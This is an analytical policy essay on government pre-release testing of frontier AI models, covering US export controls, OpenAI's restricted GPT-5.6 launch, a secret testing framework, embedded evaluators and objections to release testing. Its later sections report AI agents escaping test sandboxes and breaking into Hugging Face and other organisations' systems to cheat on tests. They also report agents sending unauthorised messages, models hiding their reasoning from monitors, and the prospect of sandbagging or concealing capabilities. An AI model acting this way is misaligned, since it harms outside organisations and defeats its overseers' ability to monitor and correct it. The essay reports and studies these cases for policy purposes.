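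The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic obeyed the directive but argued that no developer can prevent every narrow bypass, so recalling models over them would halt new releases across the industry. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases if a statute made the process transparent, fair and clear and based decisions on technical facts.

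When the controls ended, Anthropic also promised to give government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said its technical staff would help the testers, and it offered computing power for government research. These commitments are useful but voluntary, and Anthropic did not say who would decide which models qualified.

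### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the same time. It had been showing the model to the government for about a month, including at meetings its chief executive, Sam Altman, held at the White House in early June. On 25 June, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology policy office had asked the company to limit the launch to a small set of partners. Axios said this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

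OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview the next day. Accounts differ on who chose the participants. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved the roughly 20 companies involved. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) only that it had shared their participation with the government. The difference matters because officials who only receive a list cannot remove companies from it.

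CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). The White House then cleared a wider launch, according to an Axios report cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

In this case, the law allowed the government only to ask for cooperation. The framework under the June order was not due for another five weeks, and even that was supposed to leave the public release date to the developer. In practice, the White House had something very close to a right to delay the release. It asked for a pause, had its tests done, and then let the launch go ahead. Because it agreed in the end, this case doesn't show whether it also had a right to block the release.

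OpenAI described its decision as voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's situation, according to Fortune (2026). That description has some merit, because OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate. It wanted a repeatable process for future models and thought a short preview was the best route to a broad release within weeks. It mentioned no threat in its announcement. Companies often accept requests from governments they also hope to sell to, and not every such decision is coerced.

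But whether OpenAI had a real choice depends on what would have happened if it had refused. It had just seen its competitor Anthropic lose its two newest models everywhere under an order that took effect immediately. If OpenAI had launched anyway, the Commerce Department could have tried a similar order against it. The preview delayed OpenAI's general sales by thirteen days, while Anthropic's customers went without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. A company that compared the two would have found it hard to refuse, even if nobody had mentioned export controls.

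Several lawyers and analysts expected voluntary testing to become close to compulsory, or have since concluded that it did. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the June order a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. Lawyers writing on Mondaq thought the risk of national security scrutiny and reputational damage might make participation close to compulsory. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) goes further and describes the administration's system as "de facto" licensing.

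The GPT-5.6 case supports the view that the government can in practice delay a release, but it doesn't prove that the government can block one, as a licence would imply. OpenAI would have broken no law by refusing the government's request. Even so, the evidence suggests that "voluntary" is a poor description, because officials had recently shown that they could shut a product down. The next company to receive such a request would probably take little comfort from being legally free to refuse.

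An informal power like this lacks the limits a statute could impose. OpenAI had no published standard to meet, no deadline for the officials' decision, and no obvious way to appeal. This invites suspicion that officials could favour their political friends. The arrangement is also unreliable for anyone who wants strict testing, since officials could stop asking at any time. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks.

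### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework had been completed by its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) lists what the document should contain under the order: how developers can find out whether a model is covered, the confidentiality and security rules for government access, and which trusted partners get the model early. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The tests cover hacking ability (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026), and developers can choose not to take part.

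The White House would not publish the framework, although the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that unclassified material does not have to be shared with everyone. Keeping the benchmark secret seems reasonable, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape designation. Withholding how long the government keeps a model, or what a developer promises when it joins, seems harder to justify.

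Representatives of Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies reviewed the framework in Washington on 4 August, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini describes the document they reviewed as a draft, although the White House had called it complete the day before. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

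Companies were already submitting models before the framework existed. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director expressed interest in access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The order covers only models above the cyber threshold, so access to all models would require a much wider programme.

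In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had still not released the framework. Neither the government nor the companies had to disclose test results, or even which developers were taking part, though Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra. That month, the National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until American authorities had tested them, according to Politico, as cited by ITPro.

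By mid-October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Without the text, outsiders can't be certain how much power the US government now has over a release. If the framework includes a promise not to launch until the tests are finished, developers who join have given the government a contractual right to delay their releases. Otherwise, the government can still only invite developers to take part and apply whatever pressure it chooses.

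### Proposals for change

The administration's next plans lean towards self-regulation. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September gives government testers no new power. Earlier that day Trump promised not to limit AI development, and afterwards praised the companies for "self-policing", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

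On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a body called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by 1 February 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority, so it can advise on a right to test models or delay their release but cannot create one.

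Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. American stockbrokers already work under such a body, which writes rules and fines members who break them. It has power because the law requires most brokers to join and a government agency supervises it. Without such a law, an AI equivalent could test models and criticise its members, but a developer that disliked the results could leave.

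The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposed two changes to the June order on 9 October. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no expert outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already work for the defence department and have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

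The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The criteria would describe the functions a partner performs, so that a hospital or a water company could see whether it qualified. Both changes would improve how officials use their existing powers, though they would cause some delay. Neither would make testing compulsory, and the White House could probably adopt both without waiting for Congress.

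The government would need legislation, or at least a much bolder reading of existing law, to have a right to test models. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would set up mandatory Energy Department reviews of advanced AI systems. Hawley repeated his case for it on the day Trump signed the order, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, has also called for legislation. The Congressional Research Service lists other proposals, including the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a House bill that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.

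The elections of 3 November may help these bills. Novak reports in *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This* that Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats, with some races undecided. The Justice Department task force in his title will pursue fraud and foreign misuse of American AI, and it has no stated role in testing models before release. The new Congress meets in January, a few weeks before the Super Intelligence Force must report. Congress could pass a law giving the government the right to test models or delay their release, but Trump could veto it and has promised never to "stifle" the technology.

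## The argument for a government tester

How much power a government tester should have depends on why governments should test models at all. British ministers gave several reasons in 2023, and American officials have since repeated some of them. Put in order, the reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. A new model can seriously harm people who have no say in its release.
2. Its developer has commercial reasons to test too little or to report too favourably, and no common standard binds it.
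3. Some tests need secret knowledge of weapons or cyber operations that only governments hold.
4. A public body answers to the public, and it can warn the people who must prepare.

The conclusion is that a government body should test the model before release.

The danger to outsiders is a reason to test the model, and the developer's commercial interests are a reason to have someone independent do it. An independent firm could meet both needs, so the case for a government tester rests mostly on the government's access to secret information and its accountability to the public.

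### Harm to people who had no say

Sunak (2023) warned in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and could help criminals with cyberattacks and fraud. He added that, in the most extreme case, humanity could lose control of AI completely. Most victims of a biological attack would never have used the model that helped the attacker.

These were forecasts in 2023, but models have since broken into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with testing them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Claude models escaped test environments that should have been sealed and entered other organisations' real systems. Both companies were still testing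 the models, so these cases are better evidence that AI can hurt bystanders than that a check just before release would protect them.

A sceptic can answer that the worst harms are uncertain and that delay also harms people. Sunak conceded that some experts think a loss of control will never happen, and he told his audience not to lose sleep over it. Raimondo, in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, estimated that finding cures for cancer even one year sooner could save millions of lives. Cancer patients have no say in a model's release either, and they are harmed if officials hold back a useful model because of a remote danger.

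But some of the possible harms are too large to learn from by trial and error. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that traditional high-risk industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. That approach may not work if the first accident is global or irreversible. The harm from delay also depends on how long the tests take, and UK AISI planned to finish its lightest ones within two weeks. The cancer patients are a good reason to test quickly and to avoid blocking a release on thin evidence, but a much weaker reason to skip testing.

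### The developer's incentives

Sunak's best-known line was that governments should not rely on developers "marking their own homework". He pointed out that developers compete to build the best models fastest, and that even they do not always know what their models could become capable of. He repeated the phrase at the end of the Bletchley summit, according to City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*. In the British institute's founding document, the UK government also complained that developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency.

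Developers' own safety policies support the complaint. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best-scoring policy on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Several measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released, so the whole industry could lower its standards together. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on internal audit. The scores involve judgement, and they measure what companies put in writing, which may differ from what they do. A developer with a vague policy may test carefully, but if it stops, outsiders have few written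 commitments to point to.

Developers can reasonably reply that a harmful release could drive away customers and bring lawsuits. They also invite outside testing. OpenAI, for example, has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, accepts that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims and add expertise, and describes how its members use them "where appropriate".

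That phrase lets the developer decide when an outside check is appropriate. A developer that has already seen alarming results in its own tests has the most to gain from deciding against one. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said in a talk that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

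The claim that no common standard binds developers is weaker than it was in 2023. The EU now has enforceable duties, and developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice that sets criteria for their safety policies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy and allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach of it. But each company writes its own policy, so the California law holds each one to its own standard, and a company that makes vague promises is less likely to be fined.

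An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre objected that Sunak had condemned self-marking and then seemed content to let it continue. This was a fair description, since Sunak chose to build expertise in government before regulating, and his new institute could not require anyone to hand over a model.

### Private evaluators, embedded staff and auditors

An outside tester can be private. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, has probably gone furthest in showing what a private tester can do. Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published a review of the company's case and its redactions. In October, METR (2026) described a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, attacked the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents inside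 the company and found several new vulnerabilities.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies, with access similar to an employee's. An embedded evaluator can watch training, talk to staff and ask why a model behaved as it did. UK AISI and CAISI, by contrast, have mostly worked on models that developers hand over to them.

The terms vary a good deal. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, but not to user data, legal matters or details of model architecture. METR will publish its analysis. Anthropic cannot block publication but can ask for redactions in categories fixed beforehand. The evaluators must not own shares in Anthropic or take its funding.

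Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture clearly does not meet.

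OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether its models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can tell the public if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised.

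Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

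The voluntary White House accord is a looser arrangement. Its signatories pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies. Illinois and California have turned to state law for outside auditors. A law can require a company to hire an auditor every year, which neither the accord nor the September pledges can do. But the usefulness of the auditor's findings depends on the standard it audits against, because a company that fully complies with a weak safety policy can pass.

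| | Embedded evaluator | Outside auditor | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A non-profit's own funders, or the developer | Not settled under the accord | Taxpayers |
| What it examines | Training, staff, records and models, within agreed limits | Whether the company's practices match a standard | Usually the model, often with its safeguards reduced |
| Secret knowledge of weapons | Only if a government shares it | Only if a government shares it | Yes |
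| Who can limit publication | The developer, on agreed grounds | Depends on the contract or the law | Officials and ministers, plus the developer under its agreement |
| If the developer refuses | It can protest publicly | It can protest, or a state law may penalise the developer | Much the same in Britain and the US; in the EU the developer risks a fine |

Many private assessors are small, and Tech Policy Press warns that financial dependence on the companies they evaluate creates an inherent conflict of interest. Good rules can reduce this conflict. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, refuses any funding that depends on its results and keeps control of its own write-ups, though developers can have confidential business information removed. Such rules do not help if the developer picks an evaluator that lacks them.

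A government can pay its testers without asking the developer for money, and it can pass a law that penalizes developers that refuse testing. Britain and the United States have not passed such a law, so their institutes' advantage over METR on this point is only potential. UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch and had to accept that, as a private evaluator would have. Private evaluators are now better placed in some ways, because they can see how a company trained a model and what its staff knew. METR has also published reviews of American models while the American government has mostly stopped publishing its own.

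The developer's incentives justify an outside tester but do not show that it must be public. A well-funded non-profit with a right to publish would solve most of the problem Sunak described. But it would still need the developer's permission to test, and the company could withdraw that permission when the findings became most inconvenient. Public and private testers can also work side by side. In 2023 the British government wrote that its institute would complement private evaluators, not compete with them.

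### Knowledge that only governments hold

The British founding document states that only governments can run evaluations on national security because these need very sensitive knowledge. Suppose a tester asks Kestrel, the imaginary model, how to make a nerve agent. A chemist could judge whether the answer sounds plausible, but to judge whether it would help a real weapons programme, the tester needs to know which steps people usually fail at. A government may classify that information. The same goes for cyber operations, since intelligence agencies know of unpublished weaknesses and techniques.

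CAISI has built its work around this advantage. In its May 2026 announcement, it said that its agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, that experts from across the government may take part, and that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

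A critic could reply that government knowledge is less exclusive than this suggests. Much of the expertise in biology and computer security is in universities and private firms, and the British founding document said tests of dangerous capabilities would draw on specialists "inside and outside of government". Governments can also share secrets with people they have vetted, such as staff at the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to use as assessors.

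These objections are mostly right, but they affect who carries out the test more than who is responsible for it. Even if a research centre runs the test, the government still has to choose which secrets to share, vet the staff and judge the result, none of which a private evaluator can arrange by itself. However, only tests for weapons and some cyber operations require state secrets. Private evaluators can test just as well whether an agent lies to its user or books the wrong flight, because those tests don't need secret information.

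### Whether a secret result can be publicly accountable

The UK government wrote in 2023 that states had a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations", and expected these to act as an early warning system. Sunak added that only nation states had the "power and legitimacy" to keep their people safe. The claim that government testing would give early warning is much easier to defend than the claim that it would be accountable to the public.

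If Kestrel can break into hospital networks, the hospitals need to know before criminals get the model. Its developer may not know which hospitals are exposed, and cannot order any of them to act. It may also struggle to share findings with other developers, because competition law and trade secrets limit what they can disclose. The British government hoped that its institute could serve as a trusted intermediary between developers. The June order, as published in the Federal Register, directs the Treasury to form a similar intermediary for software. This is a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that finds and checks vulnerabilities and coordinates the distribution of patches. The order also directs officials to make security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get.

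The government can do all of this without publishing anything. Officials can warn a hospital in confidence, and they should do so if a public report would show attackers how to exploit a weakness before the hospital has fixed it.

Accountability is harder to reconcile with secrecy. A tester is publicly accountable if outsiders can find out what it did, judge how well it did it, and impose some consequence if it did badly. Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, welcomed Sunak's 2023 remark about AI companies marking their own homework, but told the Morning Star that the job called for "well-resourced national supervisors with democratic accountability". A government that publishes neither results nor rules does not provide that accountability.

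The American record on publishing test results is poor. In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the new order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. As a civilian agency, CAISI had been able to share findings with the public and other researchers, and analysts doubted that this would continue under the security agencies. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* quoted Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, who said that the government should explain decisions of such public consequence to the public and had not done so.

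Secrecy about weapons does not explain all of this. In October 2024, about 40 researchers attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, in an exercise that NIST ran at a security conference. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, but NIST never published the report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST withheld it to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden as well. The sources are anonymous and NIST declined to comment, but company representatives attended the exercise, so the report seems unlikely to have contained national secrets.

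A government tester can keep some information secret and still be accountable, if officials are careful about what they withhold. They have to hide the benchmark questions and the details of an attack, at least for a while. They can safely tell the public which models the government tested, under what rules, who made the decision and whether the developer fixed the problem. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), sets out reporting principles for government agencies as well as companies and private evaluators.

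A government could use METR's method for the part of a test result it keeps secret. Somebody outside the testing agency, such as a vetted research centre or a committee of legislators, would read the complete result and tell the public whether the published version described it fairly. Citizens would still have to trust the reviewer, but would no longer rely on the tester alone.

A classified result can therefore be publicly accountable, but the secret US framework of 2026 is not. UK AISI comes closer because it publishes many of its findings. The fourth premise describes what a public body can do if its government allows it. A government that suppresses inconvenient results gives up much of its advantage over METR.

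Together, the premises make a good case for a government body that tests for weapons and cyber capabilities, warns the people at risk and publishes what it safely can. They do not show that governments should run every test or decide which models people may use.

### The comparison with drug approval

Critics of self-policing often compare AI to medicines. CNBC reports the complaint that letting AI companies write their own rules is like letting pharmaceutical companies sell drugs without regulatory clearance. Raimondo came closest to an official endorsement of this view when she told a meeting of testing institutes in November 2024: "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released." In the same speech she said that her institute was not a regulator, so it could not enforce this.

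The most useful lesson from drug approval is that the burden of proof falls on the company, which has to show that its product works and is acceptably safe. The company also runs the trials itself, while the regulator sets the standard, examines the evidence and can refuse approval. This is closer to a strict version of the reporting scheme that Mulani and Whittlestone proposed than to UK AISI, whose staff test models themselves but cannot refuse approval.

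*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how an AI version might develop. At first companies would share their own test results, and later independent bodies such as the national institutes would run tests too. In time, a regulator could decide whether to authorise high-risk models. If the tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

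The comparison with drugs fails because a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose. A drug company names the disease its drug treats, and the trial measures the effect on patients who have it. With AI, Belfield notes, people often learn what a system can do only after training it, or even after deploying it. Drugs also have unexpected side effects, which is why regulators keep monitoring them after approval. But patients don't look for new side effects, whereas thousands of users, some of them criminals, will try to get a new model to do things its developer never imagined.

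Stelling and colleagues found that most developers scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had yet identified. A regulator can demand trials only for dangers that it suspects. If it approved Kestrel, it could honestly state that the model had passed certain tests on a certain date, but not that it was safe. The British institute was right to refuse to use the word "safe".

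Drugs and AI models also differ in how long they can wait for approval. Raimondo said that a new cancer drug takes years of testing and billions of dollars, and that 97% of these drugs fail to get through clinical trials. A cancer drug that arrives after ten years is still useful, but a frontier model would be obsolete. In one respect, though, the case for testing looks stronger for AI than for drugs, because the victims of a cyberattack haven't agreed to the risk, as patients who take a risky drug usually have.

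### The comparison with car crash tests

Crash tests look more like what the AI institutes do, because government staff break the product themselves. According to AP, the US road safety agency runs cars with dummies inside into walls and measures the effects on the dummies. It then shares the data with the public and sets national standards. It does not license each new model of car before sale, since American carmakers certify for themselves that they meet the standards.

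Published results and a common test carry over well from car safety to AI. Every car hits the same kind of wall, so buyers can compare cars and manufacturers cannot choose an easier test. In *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, Haven (2024) drew on American safety testing in transport and aviation to suggest how to judge CAISI's first agreements with developers. She asked how much the companies would share, whether the agency had the skill to test their models, whether the plan could work in practice, and what would happen if the tests found a problem. In her view, trust in those older industries came from enforceable standards. The agreements did not set out what would follow a bad result.

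A crash test is still useful when carmakers know it in advance, because strengthening a car to do well in it also makes passengers safer in many real crashes. An AI model trained on the test questions, however, may be no safer, so testers have to keep some of the questions secret and replace them often. Replacing questions makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, and keeping them secret makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

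Stelling and colleagues warn that AI systems might conceal dangerous capabilities during testing, which a car cannot do in a crash test. The road safety agency can also use decades of accident records to work out which crashes matter. AI testers have only a few years of incidents, many involving obsolete models, and NPR found researchers who doubted that test results are much of a guide to behaviour outside the test. A driver can learn from a crash rating roughly what will happen in a known kind of accident, but a good result for Kestrel would mean only that capable people had tried for a few weeks to make it do harm and failed.

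## The objections to testing at the point of release

Critics object that testing at the point of release comes too late, causes delays, gives politicians leverage over companies, and misses the developers most likely to cause trouble. Some of these critics want the government to leave developers alone, while others want it to start testing much earlier.

### Release comes too late

This objection rests on the claims that unreleased models can already harm people outside the company and that a test tied to the release date will not detect the danger in time. The events of July 2026 support both claims.

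That month, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, mainly to find a way to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never meant to release drove most of the activity. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, played a smaller part.

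Events at OpenAI in June are awkward for supporters of release testing. OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after the White House asked it to hold the model back from the public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by agents in a test, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. The government was concentrating on a model about to go on sale while agents inside OpenAI were already breaking the rules. The June order would probably not have helped, because it sets the timing of the government's access by counting back from a planned release, and the research model had no release date.

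OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Out of 141,006 test runs, the company found six in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the runs affected three organisations and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left a connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

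Both companies had reduced the models' safeguards, as testers often do when they measure capabilities. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. If so, its models were more dangerous during the tests than they would have been after public release.

A report by Axios on 24 November added to the concern, citing more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic that some staff thought too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, the main allegation is that some models hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that some staff thought they could fix the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models.

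The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot examine the models to check their claims. But Anthropic conceded in its reply to Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If a company keeps a model in-house because it seems dangerous, a tester who examines models only at release will not see it. Such a tester will see fewer of the most dangerous models as developers become more careful about what they release.

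Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in a Politico newsletter, republished by Encode, that many of the most worrying risks come from companies' internal use of models. She said extra barriers to release would not reduce those risks and would lengthen the period in which outside experts cannot study the models.

The obvious reply is to start testing earlier, either during training or before staff begin using the model. OpenAI's investigation offers some support for testing during training. It found that agents tried to cheat and sent each other unauthorised messages more and more often during a training run that contributed to the research model. A tester reading the records in May might have noticed this increase.

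However, OpenAI found the pattern using monitoring tools it had improved with hindsight, so an outside tester might also have missed it. In late May, some OpenAI staff saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much this mattered. An outside tester would have helped only if it could report directly to someone with the authority to stop the work.

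Testing before internal use would have helped less. The agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that required testing first would have created the same danger. Testing in a government laboratory carries this risk too, as UK AISI's own incident that July showed. In these cases, checking whether the test environment was properly sealed would have been more useful than testing the model again. Anthropic now wants developers and their testing partners to hold such environments to the same security standard as any other system that runs its models.

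Testing during training also has practical drawbacks. The model keeps changing, so a result from March may not describe the model in April, and many research models never become products. If the threshold for testing is secret, developers may not know which models it covers. A commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* pointed out that most developers' staff have no security clearance, so they would have to ask whether the June order's classified threshold applied to the model they were training.

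These drawbacks are a reason to limit early testing to the largest training runs and those where the developer has already seen something alarming. The release test is still useful because a finished product has safeguards that an unfinished model lacks, and someone has to check them before the public can try to get past them.

### Testing costs time

Those who worry about delay argue that developers produce new models within months, that government reviews take longer, and that foreign competitors will not wait. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) compares a possible AI review with the American safety review of new aircraft, which takes five to nine years.

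Concern about China shaped the June order. On the day in May when Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier draft, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, write that David Sacks had telephoned him that morning and reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American development and give China the lead. Trump later said that the draft "could've been a blocker", according to the Hoover Institution. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* reports that Kevin Hassett, the head of the White House's National Economic Council, raised the idea of licensing models much as the government licenses medicines, and that the technology industry and others in the White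 House resisted it.

Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft order but accepted that its 90-day window was "a real cost in a fast-moving race". Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that takes part may launch later than a competitor that does not. Models may also have to wait their turn for review. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models, and doubt that CAISI has the resources to review so many.

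The best reply is that the government can test while the developer does its own final checks. Suppose Kestrel's developer needs all of June for these checks and plans to launch on 1 July. If officials receive the same version on 1 June and finish by the end of the month, the launch date need not move. If they wait until the developer has finished, the launch slips to the end of July. The developer's staff still have to spend time answering questions, and officials may need to repeat some tests if the model changes during June. The tests are meant to find bad results, and a bad result could still delay the launch.

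If the developer keeps training its next model while officials test the current one, a month of testing per model makes every launch one month late. The delay grows from one model to the next only if testing also holds up research, or if the company loses sales that would have paid for research.

How much a testing delay matters for competition with China depends on the size of the American lead. UK AISI estimated that lead at four to seven months for cyber tasks. A one-month delay would use up a modest part of it, while a 90-day delay could use up most of it if the lower figure is right. But a developer can still use a model for research while its launch is delayed, so the delay would hold back customers before it held back the country's laboratories.

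In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it slowed down. They all wanted a larger lead, but none had a clear answer. Qian notes that evaluations had shown Chinese models behind for the past year, yet many Americans still talked as if China were about to overtake them. She thinks the problem has more to do with psychology than with measured capabilities. She argues that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI development unless Americans address their anxiety about losing a race to China.

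Chinese developers may also face more restrictions than proponents of this argument assume. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* reports that the Chinese government has sent officials to AI companies to discuss possible limits on the release of the most advanced models. These are only discussions, but they make it harder to assume that Chinese developers would use every month that American ones spent on testing.

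Some American officials share the worry about China but still support testing. Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, warned in October that slowing AI development would not stop adversaries from advancing. In the same interview, reported by MeriTalk, he said companies must test their products before release and that the government would not simply take their word for it.

The industry is also divided. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renewed their calls for tighter rules and pointed to their own decisions to pause some testing and releases (Grande, 2026). Accidents also cause delays. OpenAI delayed its largest training runs after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs that its models had reached the internet. The argument from delay is therefore strong against a long review that begins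 only when the developer has finished, but weak against a few weeks of parallel testing, which is closer to what UK AISI planned for most models.

### Testing gives politicians a lever

Officials sometimes want to punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety, and they can do so if they have the power to delay its product or help choose which customers get it first. When the standard is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was political or technical.

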